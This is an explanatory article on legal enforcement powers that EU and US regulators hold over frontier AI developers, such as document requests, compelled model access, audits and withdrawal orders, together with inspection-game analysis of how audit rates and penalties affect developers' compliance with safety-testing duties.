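# Reserve enforcement powers over AI developers and how often regulators should use them

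## What reserve enforcement powers over AI developers are

A reserve enforcement power is a legal power that a regulator keeps for exceptional cases. In AI regulation, the clearest example is the power to order a company to take a model off the market. Routine supervision consists of reports, meetings, questions and reminders about missing documents, and most of it relies on companies' consent. A reserve power matters when a company refuses to cooperate or when there is no time to ask.

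By August 2026, authorities in both the European Union and the United States were asserting such powers over the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is much clearer what these powers allow regulators to do than how they affect the companies' conduct. Developers might behave better simply because the powers exist, only after seeing a regulator use them, or only if regulators use them often.

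Whether a power is routine or reserve depends partly on how often the regulator uses it. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on AI models, describes its talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Yet one of those formal powers is only a request for documents. Joel Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that developers are watching whether the Commission will send such requests routinely or only in exceptional cases. A regulator that sent one every quarter would make this reserve power routine without any change in the law, though product recalls seem unlikely to become routine in the same way.

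### Access, audits and halts

Compelled access is a regulator's power to make a developer open a model, its records or its staff to examination. It lets the regulator learn things that the developer knows but an outsider with an ordinary account mostly cannot find out, such as how the model behaved in internal tests and how it behaves with the safeguards off.

An audit, or inspection, is a check by the regulator or its agent on whether a developer is following the rules. Audits done without notice also provide information, but the main reason for surprise is deterrence. A developer that can't predict the date has to keep its records in order all year, because it won't have, say, three weeks' warning in which to fix them.

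A halt order requires a developer to stop, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can end a harm directly, even if nobody learns anything from it and it deters no one. How well this works depends on how the developer released the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off within hours. If the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copies will keep running on other people's machines despite the order.

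### What the law allows in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the fullest set of these powers. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it classes as carrying "systemic risk". The powers are in *Article 91* on documents, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on measures and *Article 101* on fines, which the European Commission reproduces in their July 2026 wording. They have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

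Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that a developer already has to draw up, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

Article 92 gives the Commission the power to compel access to a model. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may evaluate the model itself, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do it. An evaluation is permitted only if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission set out the extent of this access on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access can extend to source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and alter the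 system's state during use. It can match every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' work. This is a sensible precaution because a developer that could read the test questions could prepare the model for them.

When the Commission requests access under Article 92, it must state its reasons and set a period for compliance, so it cannot arrive unannounced.

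EU law does allow unannounced inspections for some AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, as distinct from the models they run on. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The amendment put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks whether goods on sale are safe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) sets out those powers, which include inspecting sites unannounced, acquiring samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineering them. Under the 2026 amendment, officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can call on the police if the company obstructs them,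 and they need a judge's authorisation where national law requires one. A company that refuses an ordered inspection risks penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses.

This is the closest thing in these laws to a surprise audit of an AI developer, but it has two large gaps. It covers only premises in the Union, which excludes a headquarters in San Francisco. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems also do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so inspectors will have comparatively little to check before then.

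The halt power is in Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". As the Article is worded, a request to withdraw a model need only be necessary and appropriate. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the developer appears, on a first look, to have infringed the Act. A developer of a systemic-risk model can also settle by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

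Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission can impose a fine on any of four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to supply information or supplying misleading information, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and denying access for an evaluation. Blocking an evaluation is therefore "finable on its own", as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini put it in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

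Christoph gives a lower ceiling for refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all four grounds. If the ceiling for refusals were lower, a developer hiding a grave breach might do best to refuse to cooperate and pay the smaller fine. A single ceiling removes that advantage, at least for maximum fines. Even the EU's power to withdraw a model relies first on fines when a company is defiant, because the Commission "requests" a withdrawal and can fine a developer that ignores the request.

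### What the law allows in the United States

The American power comes from export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs those controls for the Commerce Department, may inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter is written, confidential and sent to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, often before imposing public restrictions.

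An export licence requirement can act as a halt order. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If the Commerce Department requires a licence for access by any foreign person, the requirement therefore covers foreign users in the United States as well as those abroad. A developer that cannot sort its customers by nationality has to shut out all of them, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after Commerce sent it the first letter imposing such a requirement on an AI model.

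It is unclear whether the law reaches this far. Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the rule on exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks it now. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that someone who sends a prompt to a model never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could answer that access leaks the technology because foreign laboratories can train copies on a model's replies, a practice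 called distillation. The essay considers this argument weak, because people can also reverse-engineer compiled software, yet the rules on releases to foreigners exclude it.

The criteria are as uncertain as the authority. Members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Commerce what standard it had applied, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the requirement. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the law had required no review by other agencies. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called Commerce's letter "standardless". His complaint is about fairness, but the lack of a standard also affects deterrence, because a developer that does not know what conduct brings a letter cannot avoid that conduct. The letter gives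 Commerce the power to halt but no right to examine the model, whereas the EU has a series of steps that starts with requests for documents.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a more explicit power. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the federal cybersecurity agency order leading developers to build in ways to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop.

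The state laws are closer to routine supervision. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act gives no one the power to order a model withdrawn. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, which the other two laws do not require.

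### Three effects and a condition

A reserve enforcement power can change AI developers' behaviour in three ways. The existence effect is the change that comes from a legislature creating the power, before anyone has used it. The use effect is the change that follows a single use. The frequency effect is the change that follows when a regulator starts using the power more or less often.

The effect of having enforcement powers and the effect of using them are hard to tell apart in practice. The EU offers an unusual chance to isolate the first, because its duties on developers of new models applied from August 2025 but the powers to enforce them came a year later. Better compliance around August 2026 would suggest that the powers made the difference rather than the duties, though developers knew the date years ahead and could prepare for it. Christoph's example of the second effect is the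 Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, and against several other platforms after that. None of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, yet in his account platforms began to take the law more seriously. He gives no measurements, so this is an informed observer's impression.

Using an enforcement power against a company can deter that company from breaking the rules again, which is called specific deterrence, and can deter other companies from breaking them, which is called general deterrence. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers and they all follow the same news, a single case could plausibly influence the whole industry.

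The simplest account of deterrence is a comparison of expected loss with gain. Let b be what a developer gains from a violation, f what it loses if the regulator catches it, p the chance of an inspection, and d the chance that an inspection finds the violation. The violation does not pay if

p × d × f ≥ b.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could save €30 million by skipping a required safety test. The maximum EU fine is €300 million. If an inspection would uncover the omission half the time, the condition is p × 0.5 × 300 ≥ 30, so the developer must expect at least a one-in-five chance of inspection. This assumes the developer keeps the €30 million even if it is caught. If it loses that gain when caught, b is the gain from an uncaught violation, the condition becomes p × d × f ≥ (1 − p × d) × b, and the required probability falls to about 18%.

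The three effects act on p and f in different ways. Creating a power raises p or f above zero. Using it once changes what developers believe p and f to be, and using it more often raises p itself. A halt order counts toward f, since months without revenue from a leading model could cost a developer far more than any fine. In theory, a large enough f makes up for a very small p. The condition's main weakness is that it treats p as fixed, even though a regulator decides whom to inspect partly by guessing who is cheating.

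Regulators need to consider separately how often to audit and how often to halt. An audit informs the regulator even when it finds nothing wrong. A clean result shows what ordinary practice looks like and lets the regulator send its few specialists elsewhere, so it can make sense to audit at a steady rate and to include developers nobody suspects. Halting a developer that has done nothing wrong takes a working product away from its users without preventing any harm. A regulator can therefore sensibly set a number of audits per year, but for halts it has to decide how much evidence is enough and let the number depend on what developers do.

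## The inspection game and why larger penalties may not reduce violations

A regulator with no fixed schedule inspects the companies it suspects, and a company takes more risks when it doesn't expect an inspection. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it thinks the other will do. Game theorists call this an inspection game. An inspector decides whether to check and an inspectee decides whether to violate the rules, each without seeing the other's choice. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the subject to arms control problems of the 1960s, and researchers have since applied it to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

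Under the standard assumptions of the inspection game, a larger penalty leads the regulator to inspect less and does not change the rate of violations.

### Four outcomes, none of them stable

The game has one developer with one duty, such as running a required safety test before release. As before, the developer gains b from a violation if the regulator does not catch it. If the regulator does catch it, the developer loses f and does not keep the gain. Compliance is the baseline, with a payoff of 0.

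An inspection costs the regulator c and detects an existing violation with probability d. An undetected violation does harm h. Catching it prevents an amount v of that harm, which might be all of it if the regulator acts before release and very little if the model's weights are already public. For now, we assume that an inspection never leads to a sanction against a compliant developer.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
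|---|---|---|
| **Developer violates** | Developer: (1 − d)b − df; regulator: dv − h − c | Developer: b; regulator: −h |
| **Developer complies** | Developer: 0; regulator: −c | Developer: 0; regulator: 0 |

Let b = 10, f = 90, c = 1 and v = 20, all in millions of euros, and let d = 1, so an inspection always finds a violation. If the regulator never inspects, the developer violates and gains 10. A regulator that expects a violation will inspect, because spending 1 avoids harm of 20. A developer that expects an inspection will comply, because violating would cost it 90. But a regulator that expects compliance has no reason to spend 1 on an inspection, and once it stops inspecting, the developer goes back to violating. In each of the four outcomes, either the regulator or the developer would do better by changing its choice.

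*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares the inspection game to a penalty kick in football. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball goes, and the kicker wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper leaves open. If a kicker always shot left, goalkeepers would soon always dive left, so both players have to be unpredictable.

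### The mixed equilibrium

No pair of fixed choices is stable, but the game can have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random. Let p again be the probability of an inspection and q the probability that the developer violates. In equilibrium, each side's probability leaves the other side indifferent between its two options. If either side strictly preferred one option, it would choose that option every time, and the cycle would start again.

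For the developer, a violation ends in discovery with chance pd and goes unnoticed with chance 1 − pd. Violating is therefore worth

(1 − pd)b − pdf = b − pd(b + f).

Complying is worth 0. The developer is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives

p* = b / (d(b + f)).

This is the break-even point of the simple deterrence condition, in the version where a developer loses its gain on discovery. The game adds a second equation, for the regulator. An inspection costs c whatever it finds. It avoids harm v only if the developer has violated, which has chance q, and the inspection finds the violation, which has chance d. The harm h is there whether or not the regulator inspects, so it drops out of the comparison. The regulator is indifferent when qdv = c, which gives

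q* = c / (dv).

In the example, p* = 10/100, or 10%, and q* = 1/20, or 5%. At these rates, a violator has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 90, which averages to zero. An inspection costs 1 and has a 5% chance of avoiding 20 of harm, so it also breaks even on average.

Companies don't decide at random whether to run a safety test, so the violation probability q* needs another interpretation. Across thousands of taxpayers or factories, a q* of 5% can mean that 5% of them are cheating at any moment. With only a handful of leading AI developers, q* is better read as the regulator's belief about how likely a given developer is to be breaking a given rule, and p* as the developer's belief about how likely an inspection is.

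### Which changes reduce violations

The formula for inspections depends only on the developer's gain and loss, b and f, while the formula for violations depends only on the regulator's cost and benefit, c and v. This counterintuitive result follows from the indifference conditions, because each side's rate has to balance the other side's payoffs. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change from the example | Inspection rate p* | Violation rate q* |
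|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% |
| Loss if caught, f, rises from 90 to 190 | 5% | 5% |
| Gain from violating, b, rises from 10 to 20 | 18% | 5% |
| Chance of finding a violation, d, falls from 100% to 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Cost of an inspection, c, falls from 1 to 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Harm avoided by a catch, v, rises from 20 to 40 | 10% | 2.5% |

When f rises to 190, violating becomes less attractive at the old inspection rate, so at first the developer complies. The regulator then finds no violations and cuts inspections until violating is just worth considering again, at a rate of 5%. The larger penalty therefore halves inspections but does not reduce violations.

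Halving d, so that inspections miss half of all violations, doubles both the violation rate and the inspection rate. Each inspection is worth less to the regulator, so violations must be twice as common before inspecting is worthwhile. The regulator must also inspect twice as often to keep the developer indifferent between complying and violating.

Enforcement powers affect different variables in this game. A fine raises f. Compelled access mainly raises d, since evaluators who have it will miss less. (If the deeper inspection doubles both the cost and the chance of detection, the two changes cancel and q* doesn't change.) A halt order raises both f and v. It raises v because a regulator that can have a dangerous model withdrawn gains more from discovering it than one that can only fine the developer and leave the danger in place. In the game, then, a halt power reduces violations by making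 inspection more worthwhile, and its severity as a punishment contributes nothing to the reduction.

There is a limit below which inspections cannot deter at all. Even if the regulator inspects every time, violating pays when (1 − d)b is greater than df, or

d < b / (b + f).

In the example the limit is 10%. With d at 8%, a developer that is certain of an inspection still expects to gain 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2 from violating, so it violates every time. The regulator still inspects every time, because each inspection costs 1 and avoids 1.6 of harm on average. If d falls below 5%, an inspection costs more than the harm it avoids, and the regulator stops inspecting. If a regulator sees only the documents a developer chooses to write, d could well be below the limit for any violation that leaves no written record, and requesting documents more often would not help.

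### Tsebelis against Becker

The economist Gary Becker founded the modern economic analysis of crime in 1968. His model is the simple deterrence condition, in which the offender takes the chance of detection as given, so raising either that chance or the punishment reduces crime. Becker suggested combining very high penalties with very low chances of detection, because detection is expensive and fines are cheap (summarised in Franckx 2002, *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*).

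The political scientist George Tsebelis objected that police respond to what they expect people to do. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella faces a fixed chance of rain, while a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who are trying to anticipate speeding. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called confusing these two problems the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway alone with nature, and gave regulation as one example. He concluded, as in the table above, that the size of the penalty affects how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, argued that a government wanting less crime should therefore change the payoffs of the police.

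Engineers who train one AI model to check another have run into the same trade-off. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how stronger penalties deter errors but weaken the incentive to audit.

Tsebelis offered his argument partly to explain why many studies had found no consistent effect of harsher sentences on crime. His explanation is possible, but there are simpler ones too. For example, most offenders don't know what the maximum sentence is. To support Tsebelis, a study would have to show that enforcement fell as penalties rose.

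### When the result fails

The result follows from the assumptions, so the dispute has been about whether the assumptions fit real enforcement. In Tsebelis's game, the two sides choose at the same time, and the regulator can't commit to anything in advance. In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992), Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen show that penalties do affect crime if the policy-maker moves first, by announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it even when inspections find nothing. Whether their finding applies to a real regulator depends on whether it can keep that commitment.

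The game also assumes that the regulator gains nothing from the penalty itself, which is why the formula for q* leaves out f. Real officials might gain from it, because a record fine can bring headlines, promotions and a bigger budget. Suppose the regulator values every €10 million of a developer's loss as much as €1 million of avoided harm. A catch is then worth 20 + 9 = 29 when f is 90, and 20 + 19 = 39 when f is 190, so doubling the penalty lowers violations from 3.4% to 2.6%.

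A harsh penalty could also have the opposite effect, by discouraging the regulator from looking for violations. The regulator might dread ordering a popular model off the market because users would be angry and a lawsuit would follow. If that prospect halves the value of a catch, from 20 to 10, the violation rate doubles to 10%.

The result also requires an interior equilibrium, in which both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. This matters for the existence effect because a new power often starts from no penalty at all. In the example with d at 50%, if a developer that is caught loses only its gain, so that f = 0, it still has a 50% chance of keeping 10 under constant inspection, so it always violates. The same is true for any f below 10. Introducing a penalty above 10 cuts the violation rate from 100% to 10%, but raising that penalty further, even from 20 to 2,000, leaves the rate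 at 10%.

Developers differ in what they stand to gain, however, so larger penalties can reduce violations by some of them. A developer that would gain 100 by skipping the test always violates when f is 90, because the limit on d is then 100/190, or 53%, and inspections find only 50% of violations. Raising f to 190 lowers the limit to 34% and brings this developer's violation rate down to 10% as well. A maximum fine therefore needs to be high enough for the most tempting violation, which for an AI company might be releasing a leading model months before a rival. The game gives no reason to raise the fine beyond that level.

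Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also argued that the result depends on all-or-nothing choices. If the developer can choose any amount of care and the regulator any amount of effort, each settles on a definite level, and that level responds to penalties. They found that even when choices are all-or-nothing, only small changes in penalties have no effect. They compared this to a shopper who must buy fifty apples or none. A modest price cut doesn't change what the shopper buys, though it might have led the same shopper to buy two or three apples if they were sold singly.

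In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) responded with two more models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two options. In both, penalties again affected only the police's behavior. Franckx then showed how both views could be right. In his model, an offender chooses among several levels of spending on compliance, and the inspector cannot commit to an inspection rate.

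His result is easiest to see if we add a half-measure to the running example. Full safety testing costs the developer 10, a skimpy version costs 4, and no testing costs 0. The fine for no testing is 100, so, as before, a developer caught without testing is 90 worse off than if it had complied, because it saved 10 on testing. The regulator gains 20 from catching a developer that did no testing, but only 0.5 from catching one that did the skimpy version, which is less than the cost of inspecting.

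If the fine for skimpy testing is 80, the developer tests fully 95% of the time and not at all 5% of the time. Any other fine above 60 gives the same result, as Tsebelis would expect. But if the fine for skimpy testing falls to 20, the developer never tests fully. It tests skimpily about 97% of the time and not at all about 3% of the time, and the inspection rate drops from 10% to 5%. So the pattern of fines determines which kinds of behaviour the developer chooses between, while the regulator's payoffs determine how often the developer chooses each. This matters for AI regulators because light fines for thin safety evaluations could make thin evaluations the norm. The EU's AI Act sets the same maximum fine for every ground, but the Commission decides the amount in each case, so it could still fine thin evaluations lightly.

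The remaining objections concern how many players there are and how often they meet. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco argued that the game should be repeated, and Peter Ordeshook argued that two players are too few. *Crime and Punishment* (Weissing and Ostrom, 1991) showed that Tsebelis's result holds in some larger games but not in others, depending on how players in similar positions affect one another. Both points apply strongly to AI, because the same few companies will face the same regulator for years, and a developer's gain from cutting corners depends on whether its rivals do the same.

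### Laboratory tests

Companies rarely reveal how often they violate rules, so the cleanest tests of the inspection game come from laboratories. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the main one, and Rauhut and Junker give its details. The two articles have the same design and number of subjects, so they count as one test.

At the University of Leipzig, 196 people first earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in groups of four. Each group had two members who could steal from each other and two inspectors, each assigned to one of them. Stealing brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other. Thieves kept the 5 points even when caught, so f was 1 or 20 in the notation used here.

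With these payoffs, the equilibrium theft rate is 50% under both punishments, but the harsher punishment should cut the inspection rate from 83% to 20%. The punishment rose midway for about half of the subjects and fell for the rest. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

| | Equilibrium | Punishment rose midway | Punishment fell midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
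| Theft, high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors did inspect less often when punishment was harsher, as Tsebelis predicted, a response that Becker's model leaves out. But inspections fell by only about 10 to 17 percentage points, while the equilibrium required a drop of 63. Theft fell by roughly 20 points, although Tsebelis predicted it would not change.

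Rauhut and Junker attribute the gap to limited reasoning. They simulated players who estimate the other side's behaviour from experience and then decide partly at random. Without randomness, the simulated players behaved on average at the equilibrium rates. With a decision rule that was about half noise, they reproduced the human results fairly well, and harsher punishment reduced theft. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment worked because people were not fully strategic. The exact fit deserves little weight, since they acknowledge that the simulation results depend heavily on the kind of noise they chose.

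It is hard to say how far this carries over to AI companies. The players in the laboratory changed groups every round and saw only the decisions of the people they had just met, so they had little chance to learn the general inspection rate, and Rauhut found that they learned slowly. A large developer has lawyers who follow every enforcement case, which might push its behaviour closer to the equilibrium and make penalties matter less than they did in Leipzig. But the regulator has not carried out thousands of similar inspections from which it could work out the break-even rate, and it may keep its inspection rate steady for years out of habit or because its budget is fixed. As long as it does, a larger penalty deters violations, as Becker said.

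The theory also predicts that paying inspectors more will reduce violations and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 subjects in a similar game of theft and inspection. Stronger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as predicted, but also increased inspections. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's incentives, as they should in this game, but also to their own, which they should not do in equilibrium. The finding supports Tsebelis's policy advice more firmly than his theory, because rewarding inspectors more reduced theft even though the players were not in equilibrium.

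*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for violators with bonuses for people who comply. In the standard analysis of its game, fines reduce violations but bonuses increase them. Bonuses can have this effect if the inspecting authority pays them, because inspecting a compliant person then becomes more expensive. In the running example, a bonus of 1 for every clean inspection would raise the equilibrium violation rate from 5% to 9.5%. In the experiment, fines did deter violations, but the effect of bonuses was much weaker than predicted. This gives regulators some reassurance that rewarding clean audits will not backfire as much as the theory predicts, but no strong reason to expect it to improve compliance.

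### What people infer from a large penalty

A severe penalty could also deter violations by making developers expect more inspections. Developers usually know the maximum fine, because it is in the law, but they don't know how closely the regulator is watching. They might therefore take a severe penalty as a sign that the regulator is serious about enforcement, even before it has inspected anyone. A developer that reasoned like Tsebelis would instead expect a regulator with large fines to spend less on inspections.

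Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured which inference people make. In their online experiment, 675 people played a single round in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points, worth about €9, that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. If an enforcer detected this, the taker lost the points and paid a sanction of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. Enforcers chose a chance of detection between 25% and 85%, and higher chances cost more. In some groups one player set the sanction and another set the chance of detection. In others one player set both, or a computer drew the sanction at random.

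The potential takers would see the sanction but not the chance of detection. Before deciding, they guessed the chance of detection for each possible sanction, and a correct guess earned 2,000 points.

Potential takers' average guess about the chance of detection hardly changed with the size of the sanction. Between the lowest and highest sanctions, it rose by about 3 percentage points when players had chosen the sanction and fell by about 5 when the computer had drawn it. But individuals differed. Of the 225 potential takers, 34% expected more detection with higher sanctions, 33% expected less, 20% expected no difference, and the rest had no clear pattern. Higher sanctions did reduce taking, but by making it more expensive to be caught rather than by changing how likely players thought detection was.

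Those who expected more detection were right about the groups in which a player chose the sanction. In those groups, enforcers chose more detection when the sanction was higher, the reverse of what Tsebelis predicted. Friehe and colleagues suggest that enforcers got more satisfaction from catching someone when the sanction was larger, which would mean the penalty entered the inspector's own payoffs. The evidence that detection rose with the sanction is fairly thin, though, because players chose one of the two highest sanctions in only 27 of 151 groups.

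AI companies can find out more than these subjects could. They can look up the regulator's budget, count its technical staff and ask other developers whether anyone has had an inspection. But without such information, a developer can probably learn little about its chance of an inspection from a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. A regulator that wants developers to think inspections are more likely before it has used its powers would do better to publish how many evaluators it has hired and how many inspections it plans.

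## Announcing an audit rate and keeping to it

When the developer and the regulator choose at the same time, the possibility of an inspection never eliminates violations. The regulator can do much better by announcing an inspection rate first and committing to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. Michael Maschler worked out the idea in 1966, and Avenhaus and colleagues show that it applies naturally to inspection games. Von Stengel (2016) writes in *Recursive Inspection Games* that only the inspector can lead, because an inspectee with a legal duty to comply can't openly declare that it will violate.

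### What a binding rate is worth

Suppose the running example keeps its numbers (b = 10, f = 90, c = 1, v = 20 and d = 1) and an uncaught violation does harm of h = 100, again in millions of euros. In the simultaneous game, the developer violates 5% of the time, so the regulator expects to lose 5 million euros. Inspections don't change that figure, because in equilibrium they cost as much as they save.

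If the regulator instead commits to inspecting with a probability just above 10%, the developer expects to lose slightly by violating, so it complies every time. The regulator inspects about once every ten periods, at an expected cost of about 0.1 per period. Its loss falls by a factor of fifty, although it inspects hardly more often than before. The developer is no worse off, since it expected to gain nothing in the simultaneous game either.

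Without commitment, some violations have to remain, or the regulator would have no reason to inspect. A bound regulator inspects anyway.

Setting the rate slightly too low does far more harm than setting it too high. At 9%, the developer gains an average of 10 − 0.09 × 100 = 1 from violating, so it violates every time and the regulator loses about 98. At 25%, the regulator loses 0.25 on audits and also deters developers that would gain up to 30 from a violation. A regulator that is unsure how much developers would gain should therefore set the rate well above its best estimate of what is needed to deter them.

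Penalties also regain the role Becker gave them. If f rises from 90 to 190, the binding inspection rate needed to deter violations falls from 10% to 5%, and this time violations stay at zero as inspections fall. For a regulator that can inspect only 7% of the time, the larger penalty raises compliance from none to full.

Inspections can also produce false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that announcing the procedures in advance still leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions. Let e be the chance that an inspection leads to a wrongful sanction against a compliant developer, which then also loses f. Complying now has an expected cost of p × e × f, and the rate that deters becomes

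p = b / (d(b + f) − ef).

With e at 5%, the rate rises only from 10% to about 10.5%. But if the announced rate works and every developer complies, every sanction the regulator imposes is a mistake. A regulator that reasoned this way would drop every case, and developers that expected this would have no reason to comply.

### Why a regulator would skip audits, and what could stop it

Once developers comply, the regulator's staff stop finding violations. Each audit still costs 1, and the staff could be doing something that looks more useful. As von Stengel notes, an inspector that cannot commit would not inspect an inspectee it expects to comply. Developers can work this out, and if they expect the regulator to skip its audits, both sides are back in the simultaneous game.

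A statute can set a minimum rate, as the Illinois law does by requiring an annual audit of large AI developers. But a legal minimum has little effect if the regulator lacks the staff to meet it. The rules in the Indian state of Gujarat set a minimum number of inspections for polluting factories, but the regulator had too few qualified inspectors for the number of violators, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

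A budget that the regulator can spend only on audits is a stronger commitment. The regulator can't use money saved by skipping an audit for anything else, so the cost c is close to zero from its point of view and it is no longer tempted to skip audits. An agency that pays for audits and urgent investigations from the same budget will probably cut routine audits first.

A lottery could make the commitment visible. Maschler imagined a "roulette wheel" that determines with a verifiable probability whether an inspection happens, and von Stengel suggests that a treaty could prescribe an overall frequency and a public randomising device. For surprise audits, the draw has to be verifiable without revealing the date. For example, the regulator could deposit a sealed schedule with a court at the start of the year and publish it at the end.

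Finally, the regulator might keep its word because it will face the same developers for years. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, models a long-lived inspector facing a population of potential offenders who are short-sighted and not fully rational. He shows that a forward-looking inspector does as well as one who could commit to an inspection probability. The result doesn't carry over directly to AI, because the leading developers also plan years ahead and might deliberately test the regulator's patience.

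In the example, how far ahead the regulator must look depends on how likely developers are to notice a skipped audit. Skipping one audit saves 1. If developers notice and never trust the announced rate again, the regulator loses an extra 4.9 in every later period, so the loss outweighs the saving after a single period. If they notice only one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.49 per period, and the regulator has to care about at least three later periods for the expected loss to outweigh the saving.

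Developers may well fail to notice if a regulator audits less often than it announced. Even if the regulator keeps to a rate of 10% a quarter, a developer has a 35% chance of seeing no audit for two and a half years. A developer would have to go about thirty quarters without an audit before luck became an unlikely explanation, since a regulator that kept to its rate would produce such a run only 4% of the time. Six developers that shared their records would have the same evidence after five quarters. Publishing the number of completed audits would therefore do more for the regulator's credibility than repeating the promise.

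### A limited stock of inspections

Many inspection regimes fix the number of visits but not their timing. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this arrangement as a game in the early 1960s. The inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, while the inspectee counts the inspections and chooses when to commit a violation. An inspection detects a violation only if both occur in the same period.

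The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector gets 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the inspectee always complies, and the inspectee gets the opposite. If the inspector uses its only inspection in the first period and the inspectee complies, the inspectee violates safely in the second. If the inspector saves the inspection and the inspectee complies in the first period, the inspectee complies again, because a second-period violation would certainly be caught. The inspector's payoffs are as follows.

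| First period | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −1 | 1 |
| **Inspector waits** | 0 | −1 |

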